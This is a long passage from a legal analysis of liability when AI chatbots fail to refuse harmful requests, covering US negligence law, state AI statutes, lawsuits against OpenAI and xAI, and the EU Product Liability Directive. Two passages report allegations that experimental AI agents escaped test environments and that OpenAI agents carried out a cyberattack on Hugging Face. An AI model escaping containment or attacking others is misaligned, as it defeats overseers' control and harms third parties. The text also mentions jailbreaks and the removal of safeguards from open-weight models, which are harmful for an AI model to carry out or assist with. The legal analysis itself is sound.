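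The Seoul pledge led companies to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all covered biological and chemical weapons, and most also set thresholds for cyberattacks. All four planned stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. None set a comparable threshold for suicide, ordinary violence or sexual images, so the frameworks offer little help to plaintiffs in most of the pending suits.

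The companies also differed in how firmly they committed themselves. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presented its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry. xAI set an unusually specific limit, allowing release only if a model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A victim's lawyer would show a jury that limit, because a model could meet it while answering 4 percent of dangerous requests, or about 400 if 10,000 people each sent one.

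A plaintiff with a biological or cyber case could reasonably argue that the largest developers now customarily test models before release, but not that they customarily meet any particular miss rate. She would need an expert to explain why the defendant's rate was too high for the danger involved, and the frameworks would be only a starting point for that explanation.

### Small and open-weight developers

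Section 13 compares a defendant with "others in like circumstances", so a start-up need not copy everything Google does. A start-up cannot hire hundreds of people to attack its models, and it may have no human reviewers at night. But Hand thought it mattered that a suitable radio cost little, and some AI safeguards are cheap too. Anthropic's newer classifiers need little extra computing, and OpenAI gives away a safety classifier. A small company has a weaker excuse for skipping an inexpensive check than for skipping months of red teaming it can't afford.

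A company's small size also doesn't reduce the danger its product poses to strangers. Under ordinary negligence law, a beginner must drive as well as a competent driver. A court could similarly hold a start-up that offers to digitally undress people in photographs to the standard of a competent developer, or expect it to sell a less dangerous product until it can afford to make this one safe.

Open-weight developers should mainly be compared with each other, because most customary safeguards depend on a hosted service. The amended Tennessee complaint tests this comparison by adding Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant. It alleges that the app used to make the teenagers' images relied on Stability AI's tools. In 2022, Stability AI said it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2. Users objected, and one called the change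 censorship. Researchers later found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent model produced a higher proportion of sexual material.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, argues that Stability AI knew how to prevent the problem and "chose not to for profit". The company replies that it has robust safeguards and takes safety seriously. Version 2 is strong evidence that the filtering was feasible, and because it is the company's own product, the comparison avoids the objection that a competitor such as Google has more money. But it is poor evidence of an industry custom, because customers rejected the filtered model and the company apparently changed course. A jury would have to decide how much popularity the model lost because the filter blocked legitimate uses, such as drawing nudes or medical illustrations, and how much because it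 blocked the uses it was meant to prevent.

### Whether the industry would write its own law

One objection to relying on custom is that companies could protect themselves from liability by all doing too little. OpenAI's clause about its rivals shows how this might happen without any agreement, since one company's careless release could give the others a reason to relax their safeguards. Weil's complaint that negligence law mostly rewards established precautions also applies.

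Under *The T.J. Hooper*, compliance with common industry safeguards is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. A trade body can also be liable for the standards it writes. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association was advising against an indirect screening test that might have excluded the blood. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care and upheld a verdict against it. An industry group that published weak safety standards for AI models might face similar claims in New Jersey, though some other states' courts have been less willing to hold standard-setters liable.

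That answer depends on jurors being willing to overrule an industry's engineers, which requires good expert evidence that few plaintiffs will have. A developer that matches its main competitors will therefore often avoid a negligence verdict, even though it has no legal guarantee of doing so. The most likely exceptions are cases like the Grok images, where ordinary people can see the danger without an expert.

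Large developers might also write standards that only they can meet. Section 13 allows a small competitor to argue that departing from such a standard did not increase the risk, or that the precaution cost more than it was worth for a product like its own. But these arguments may be expensive to make in court, and a large company can bear a lawsuit more easily than a start-up can.

### A company's own policy as evidence

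A detailed policy gives a plaintiff specific rules to accuse the developer of breaking, but American courts disagree about how far she can use them. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's highest court let jurors consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care. Virginia's courts have traditionally excluded private rules from negligence trials, partly because admitting them would punish companies for setting standards higher than the law requires.

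Indiana's Supreme Court took a middle course in *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a puddle in the store's garden area. Jurors could consider the store's manual, but the trial judge should not have let them treat it as the measure of ordinary care, because Wal-Mart might have asked more of its staff than the law required. This is also the best approach for AI policies. If OpenAI meant its model to refuse and the model answered, the policy proves that OpenAI saw the danger, but the jury should still ask what a reasonable developer would have achieved.

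The image suits also use safety policies in a way that does not depend on the standard of care. A consumer protection claim can treat a published safety policy as a statement to customers, which is deceptive if it is false. Oregon cites X's stated "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. City of Baltimore (2026), filed that March, calls xAI's rules against non-consensual sexual content "deceptive misrepresentations" because Grok itself was breaking them. A promise can also create a duty. The Tennessee plaintiffs claim negligent undertaking, under which someone who undertakes to protect others must do so carefully, at least if people relied on the undertaking or its poor performance increased their risk.

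These claims could lead developers to publish vaguer policies or none. Doe's lawyers could quote xAI's prompts in a complaint because xAI had published them, while Google's and OpenAI's remained secret. But secrecy mostly delays the evidence, because a plaintiff whose suit is not dismissed can demand internal documents. The prompt hurts xAI because it left adult sexual content unrestricted, and it would have hurt the company just as much if a former employee had produced it in court.

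Statements to investors are weaker evidence. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, named Grok's "Spicy" mode among the risks in its share-offering documents. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX also disclosed allegations about non-consensual sexual images and warned of possible liability. Companies list such risks partly to avoid shareholder lawsuits. The warning about the images also came after the scandal, so it shows little about what xAI knew in December 2025.

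### Whether liability discourages testing

Red-team reports can become evidence against the company that commissioned them, and so can reports that the law requires. American law requires online services to report child abuse material they know about to a national clearinghouse. Oregon's suit cites a rise in reports from xAI and X Corp., from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, as evidence that Grok's safeguards were failing. But the figures cover everything on X as well as Grok's output, and a company that searches harder will also report more. Federal law does not require services to search for this material, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to search less.

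The rule on custom reduces the temptation to skip testing. If red teaming before release is customary, a developer that skips it has departed from custom and has no test results to defend its design with. Good results help defendants. A developer that found a weakness, fixed it within days and kept records would look much better to a jury than one that could not say how its model behaved.

A company can learn that its model is dangerous without running formal tests. In Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a former employee alleges that he repeatedly complained about xAI's neglect of safety, particularly with Grok, and warned that this neglect virtually guaranteed unlawful acts. If he proves that, Doe's lawyers would surely want him as a witness, although a general warning is weaker evidence of foreseeability than a test in which Grok digitally undressed someone.

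Developers still have an incentive not to test for dangers that nobody else in the industry tests for. Testing would create evidence that could be used against them, and skipping it would not depart from industry custom. Many states deal with a similar problem in hospitals by keeping doctors' reviews of one another's mistakes out of malpractice suits. A similar privilege for red-team reports would encourage testing, but it would also deprive victims of some of the best evidence they could have. A narrower privilege could protect the test results but still let victims sue over a decision to release the model without fixing what the testers found.

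## How American statutes and bills would fix the standard

Juries apply the rule on custom only after someone is hurt, so a developer can't know beforehand how many harmful requests its model is allowed to answer. A legislature could set the standard in advance by listing what a model must refuse, capping the rate at which it fails to refuse, or excusing developers that pass an outside inspection. American legislatures have done little of this for general-purpose models. Their main laws on the most capable models require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

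### How a statute enters an injury suit

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision with a car while driving a buggy after dark without the lights New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself", which lawyers call negligence per se. Under section 14 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, this rule applies only if the legislature designed the statute to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. The plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the injury. In California, a violation creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

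Many claims fail because the statute was written to prevent a different type of accident. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English case that American lawyers still cite, a shipowner ignored an order requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

Under a similar rule in Section 4 of the Restatement on products, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. Jurors may consider compliance, but they can still find a defect, because many safety laws set only a minimum. Meeting voluntary standards protects a company even less. One reader of *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy researcher Dean Ball, complained that carmakers meet international standards for software safety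 and "still get sued in the US".

Some states give more protection to companies that comply. In Texas, a maker that met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby became severely disabled after taking aspirin whose warnings his Spanish-speaking mother could not read. California's Supreme Court ruled for the maker because the law required warnings only in English, and the court thought legislatures and agencies were better able to decide whether to require other languages. A developer that wants judges to defer in the same way on AI safeguards would first need a law that specifies some safeguards.

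### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
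| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same group |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

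Neither law requires a model to refuse any particular request. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own limits, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. A developer whose limit allowed its model to answer one in 20 restricted queries, as xAI's does, would only have to stay within that limit.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from public sources. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case.

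Both laws are therefore a poor basis for negligence per se. A student shot on campus has suffered a different kind of harm from the ones SB 53 addresses, so her claim would face the same problem as the sheep owner's. Even the victim of an engineered epidemic would have trouble proving causation, because a developer's failure to produce a document rarely causes illness. The victim's best case would be one in which the framework promised a biology classifier that might have stopped the attacker, and the developer switched it off to save computing power.

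The laws may matter more as a source of evidence. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, so they can't respond to the threat of lawsuits by not publishing one. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Complying with SB 53 doesn't give a developer immunity, because the law leaves duties under other laws in place.

New York nearly adopted something closer to a standard for missed refusals. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When a person used the model to cause the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and a different design or other safeguard could reasonably have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed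 the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law follows California's approach instead. The June version would still have left courts to decide most of the hard questions, including how many honest requests a reasonable safeguard may block.

### Laws about particular conversations

SB 243, another California law that took effect in January 2026, comes closer to a duty to refuse. Companion chatbot operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the protocol must include referring users in danger to crisis services. An injured person can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

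An operator with no protocol would violate the statute, as the buggy driver did. The case is harder if the operator has a good protocol but its chatbot still discusses methods with one suicidal user. The statute requires the operator to maintain the protocol, and a court could decide that an occasional failure does not violate the statute. OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but it exempts some that serve only business or productivity purposes. Adam Raine died before the law existed, so his parents cannot use it to prove negligence per se.

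California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise the main defences to a claim over a missed refusal: that the harm was unforeseeable, that somebody else was at fault, or that the harm would have happened without its model.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

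Congress can override state AI laws, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress stops it. The March 2026 White House proposal to bar states from making developers pay for other people's crimes would need an act of Congress to take effect.

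A federal rule could block some lawsuits even if it doesn't mention them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman claimed that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints. If a federal agency gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, developers could argue that a jury may not hold them liable for choosing a permitted one.

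### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by defining them as products, and it would let injured people sue their developers in federal court. A plaintiff could allege that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express warranty, or that the system was in a defective condition and unreasonably dangerous.

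To prove careless design under the bill, a plaintiff would generally need to show a reasonable alternative design, as under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Many states already apply roughly the same law to a missed refusal. The bill would help the plaintiff more by preventing developers from using contract terms to waive her rights. It would also presume that a danger is not obvious to a user under eighteen, which would weaken the argument that a teenager should have known better than to trust a chatbot.

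The bill deals with misuse partly by moving liability to deployers, who put a developer's system to use. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended purpose. This would cover a company that strips the refusals out of an open-weight model and sells the result. The provision does much less to settle what the original developer owes when an ordinary user commits a crime. The plaintiff would still have to prove proximate cause, so the developer could blame the criminal as it does now.

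The bill does not appear to have left the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Durbin is retiring then. Even if it became law, states could pass stronger protections, so developers would not get a single national standard.

### Ball's safe harbour

Developers would prefer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one for harm that users cause by misusing a model:

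1. A legislature authorises a government body to license private organisations that set safety standards. It may license several, so that different approaches can compete.
2. A developer decides whether to join. If it does, it picks an organisation and submits to its inspections.
3. The organisation certifies the developer if it meets a "heightened standard of care", and keeps checking that it does.
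4. While the certificate lasts, people injured by users' misuse cannot sue the developer in tort, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The organisation can withdraw the certificate from a developer that stops complying.
6. The government can revoke the licence of an organisation that overlooks violations.

Ball wants to certify companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Inspectors could examine how a company monitors accounts, tests for jailbreaks and responds to new ones, all of which fit product law badly. They could also pass technical information between rivals that fear an antitrust suit if they share it directly. Ball doubts that a government agency could write good technical rules quickly enough.

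The best argument for having a certifier set the standard for missed refusals is that a certifier can look at every request, while a jury sees mainly the one answer that led to an injury. A certifier could use the same test to set limits on both missed refusals and over-refusals before anyone is hurt.

The safe harbour would take a claim away from third parties and give them nothing in return. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that contracts between developers and customers could handle most harms. One reader pointed out that the liability debate is mainly about careless developers and injured strangers, who have no contract. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but the bystanders would have no say in the amount. Under his later proposal, a passer-by shot by someone who had help from a certified developer's chatbot would have to prove gross negligence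 by the developer or sue a gunman who probably has no money. A legislature could pair the safe harbour with a compensation fund. Congress did that for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it restricted suits against manufacturers and set up a fund that is now paid for by a tax on each dose.

A certificate also weakens the incentive to do better than the standard. A strictly liable developer pays less in damages whenever it cuts its miss rate, but a certified one would save nothing in damages by improving once it met the standard. The inspectors would therefore have to keep tightening the limit, and they have a reason not to because they compete for developers' business. Ball would deter lax inspectors with the threat of losing their licences, which depends on a government body noticing lax standards in a field he thinks governments struggle to follow.

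Lawyers would also dispute the meaning of "misuse", as they already do in *Raine*. If every harmful request counts as misuse, the safe harbour covers nearly all missed refusals, including those in conversations with suicidal children. If misuse means only deliberate harm to others, or only requests that users disguised, courts will have to sort cases much as they do now. Open-weight models are also hard to handle, and Ball leaves the new system to decide how to treat them.

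### Bills with similar protections

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, came closest to Ball's plan. The original bill would have let private organisations certify developers and given certified developers a defence to claims over injuries and property damage. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress that June, would protect developers from claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The act would not protect a developer whose chatbot helped a member of the public plan an attack.

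Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, went further in one respect. It would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Ball requires an outsider to check the developer's safeguards, while SB 3444 would have given developers most of its protection just for publishing the reports. None of these three bills appears to have become law.

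Texas has enacted a narrower version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Since January 2026 it has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. A developer is not liable under the act merely because somebody else used its system for a prohibited purpose, and it has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own red teaming. The defence removes part of the reason to avoid testing, but it doesn't apply to ordinary injury suits. The act also covers few missed refusals, because a developer that trained its model to refuse did not intend the harmful answer.

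### The states' suits against OpenAI

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 mostly rely on much older laws. They filed separately in their own state courts, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, but they share outside lawyers and much of the text of their complaints. All eight use consumer protection statutes, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. The same approach worked against Meta, which had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

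Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's complaint as a guide to the others. Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers and the amount of human oversight, and of hiding features that made users dependent on ChatGPT. The state also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by selling a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and by offering unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. The last count concerns AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Montana adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa seeks larger penalties for harm to older residents.

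The complaints' main allegation about OpenAI's safeguards is that the company misdescribed them. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite a broken pledge to devote more computing to safety research, the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and warnings from insiders about rushed testing. OpenAI responded, in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that its protections for young users are "industry-leading" and that "no system can be perfect".

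A state that sues for deception avoids most of the problems an injured plaintiff faces. It generally has to show that OpenAI made a statement or omission likely to mislead consumers about something they cared about. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, propose a safer design, or show that a refusal would have saved a particular person. OpenAI also cannot defend a false advertisement by arguing that a user's crime was the superseding cause of the harm. But the state must still identify a claim specific enough to be false, and a vague boast about caring for safety may not count. OpenAI can also point to system cards in which it published its models' failure rates.

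Unfairness claims avoid less of the defect question. Federal law, which Arizona's courts may use as a guide, defines a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If Arizona argues that OpenAI should have checked ages or tested more, the court will have to weigh those precautions against their expense and drawbacks, including over-refusals, which is close to the risk-utility test. Arkansas raises the defect question directly, because it also sues for defective design, negligence and public nuisance. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued in June, pleads product liability too.

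Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has publicly rejected weighing AI's harms against its benefits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that she quoted Sam Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and replied that the attorneys general refuse to. Altman's remark is blunt, but the risk-utility test also accepts some harm in exchange for benefits, as do laws that permit cars. Bird's position makes more sense as a complaint about honesty, because if OpenAI expected some harm, it should have told parents.

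The penalties could be far larger than under SB 53. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. But these penalties go to the state, so a family seeking compensation for a death would usually have to bring its own suit and prove everything the state could leave unproven.

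A developer could also end a deception by promising less, without training its model to refuse any more requests. But the attorneys general are asking for court orders that change how ChatGPT works, and some want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards would have to decide what it should refuse, which no legislature has yet done in any detail.

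Ball's safe harbour would not block most of these claims, because it covers tort law and not consumer protection statutes. Texas has since also sued OpenAI and Altman under its own consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November over a cyberattack by experimental OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That case concerns containing models during tests, not refusals, but its choice of law is relevant here. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety policies.

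## How European law judges the same failure

European legislators have not listed the requests an AI model must refuse either, but they have settled some questions that American courts are still arguing about. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from a defect even if they took every care.

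A directive requires the EU's member states to change their own laws, which their courts then apply. This one covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave the date as December 9, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports a correction. The older directive of 1985, which does not mention software, still governs products already on sale. A claim over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would therefore start under the old rules. The new ones could apply after a later update, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as a new one. (Recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain a directive's articles but do not bind courts.)

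The member states have until December 9, 2026 to change their laws, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A victim in a late country generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. But national judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to sue the state for the delay.

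### Software is a product, but information is not

Recital 13 lists AI systems as software and covers programs that people use through the cloud, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail in Europe. The developer of a base model could not claim a general exemption either, because Article 8 makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

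Developers' one remaining argument at this stage rests on Recital 13, which says that information is not a product and that the directive therefore does not apply to the content of an e-book. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

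A developer will compare its model's answer to that column. The victim can reply that her complaint is about the program that wrote the answer, and that recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her reply seems stronger when a safeguard was missing than when the chatbot got a fact wrong. Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it.

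### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 refers to the expectations of the public at large, not of any particular person. The public expects a chatbot to refuse to help a man plan a shooting, even if he wants that help. Article 5 protects any natural person whom the product injures, so European law avoids the problem that bystanders faced in *Horst*.

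Article 7 lists nine circumstances for courts to consider, and none of them is the cost of a safer design. The victim does not have to propose an alternative design, but cannot win merely by showing that a better product exists. It is unclear how much weight courts should give to a model's refusal of harmless requests. Courts took different approaches under the 1985 directive, which had a similar test. In a 2009 case about airbags that went off when they should not have, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked which precautions were possible and reasonable, and was willing to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge held that blood carrying hepatitis C was defective, even though for some of the period no test could have detected the virus. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the harm.

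A developer would much prefer the German approach, because it could point to the honest questions that a stricter filter would block. Under the English approach, it could still argue that most people know chatbots sometimes fail, whereas the public had not known about the risk of infected blood. An on-screen warning would not be enough by itself, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

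Recital 30 also lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every user of a hosted model gets the same version, so one victim's successful claim could help later victims prove a defect. The developer would answer that a model's failure to refuse harmful questions about medicines does not prove that it would fail to refuse them about weapons.

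### Foreseeable use and unlawful use

One of the nine circumstances is the product's reasonably foreseeable use. Under Recital 31, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A teenager who tells a chatbot that his questions are for a story easily fits that description.

Recital 46 is less helpful to victims of crime. It counts a use as foreseeable only if it is intended, ordinary, or could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The recital concerns presumptions that make claims easier to prove, but developers will want courts to read Article 7 the same way. Because planning a massacre is a crime in EU countries and suicide generally is not, the directive may protect people who harm themselves better than people whom others attack. American law has no general limit of this kind, and in *Maynard*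 Georgia's Supreme Court expressly treated deliberate, wrongful misuse as something that can be foreseeable.

Courts should hesitate before excluding all unlawful use. Under recital 32, weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, even though the hackers who exploit it are usually breaking the law. If their conduct counts, there seems little reason to exclude an attacker's request to a chatbot, at least where the developer built a safeguard to stop such requests.

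### Whether a safety filter is like a smoke alarm

Under Article 7, courts must consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A classifier that one company sells to another to block dangerous requests seems to qualify, but a chatbot does not, because people use it to get answers and its filter is only a component. The victim could argue that the filter should be judged separately, but this would add little when the same developer made both.

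Even for a filter sold separately, missing a harmful request is only one of several circumstances that bear on whether it is defective. The rule therefore does not automatically create Geistfeld's perfection tax. People expect a smoke alarm to detect a large fire in the same room, but not every fire. Similarly, they expect a filter to catch an open request for help with a school shooting.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice as evidence

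Because Article 7 also refers to the safety that the law requires, victims may rely on the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful, so victims can cite it in response to recital 46.

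The duty to assess such misuse applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment but usually not ordinary chatbots. Legislators have also postponed those rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, writes that the 2026 package of changes cut back the act and delayed a core part of it.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including testing the models with simulated attacks and reducing systemic, or large-scale, risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should use safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Examples include filtering training data, checking inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the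 whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A victim could use the chapter much as an American plaintiff uses industry custom. The chapter would help her most in a case about weapons or hacking, because the four risks it singles out are cyberattacks, loss of control over models, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must look for other systemic risks too, but the chapter does not set a standard for conversations about suicide or for sexual images.

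Breaking the code would not by itself create a presumption that the model was defective. Article 10 reserves that presumption for breaches of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act might qualify, but the developer could argue that a duty to manage large-scale risks is not meant to prevent harm to one suicidal user, and the sheep owner in *Gorris* lost on a similar point.

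The chapter may also lead developers to create useful internal records. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, explains that developers must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. Such records might identify the person who ignored a warning. That would matter more in a negligence claim under national law than under the directive, where the victim need not prove carelessness.

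### Updates and altered models

For European courts, the directive also settles much of the American debate about which version of a changing model to judge. Under Article 4, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and Article 7 requires courts to consider when that control ended. A hosted model never leaves its developer's control, so a European court could judge it as it stood when it gave the harmful answer, whatever it was like at release.

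A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the cause is software within the manufacturer's control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. But fixing a weakness does not count as admitting that the earlier version was defective.

It is less clear whether the directive covers open-weight models. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A university would often qualify, but a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services might not, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge.

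If the exemption does not apply and someone removes the model's refusals, the original developer will argue that the defect came later. The victim can answer that Article 4 extends a manufacturer's control to modifications it "authorises or consents to", and that an open licence lets anyone modify the model. Courts will have to decide whether permission to adapt a model includes permission to remove its safeguards.

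Someone who substantially alters the model and then supplies it commercially can also be liable as a manufacturer. But where no other safety rule defines "substantial", a change in the product's performance or purpose does not count as substantial if the original manufacturer foresaw it in its risk assessment. A developer that predicted the removal of its safeguards might therefore find it harder to shift liability to the person who removed them.

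### Easier proof

The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and courts in many member states demand a high degree of probability. But if her claim is plausible, the directive requires the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect.

American plaintiffs can already demand internal documents, so the disclosure rule is a bigger change for Europe. Reed Smith warns that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. Countries will also apply the rule differently. Covington (2025), another law firm, reports that Denmark's draft law would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not let courts use fines to enforce disclosure.

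A court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The example in recital 46 is an exploding glass bottle. A chatbot that gives suicide methods to someone who openly says she wants to die is fairly close to that example, but a model that produces harmful output after an expert jailbreaks it is not.

Finally, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, she need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. This lighter burden deals well with Weil's worry about opaque models, but it may not help her prove what a user would have done after a refusal, because that difficulty concerns a person's mind rather than the technology.

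The difference could decide a close case. If a missing filter had a 53 percent chance of stopping the user, an American plaintiff would narrowly succeed on that point. A European plaintiff might fail under her country's ordinary standard but succeed under the relaxed one. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control was not enough to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot use the defence merely because it did not know about the defect.

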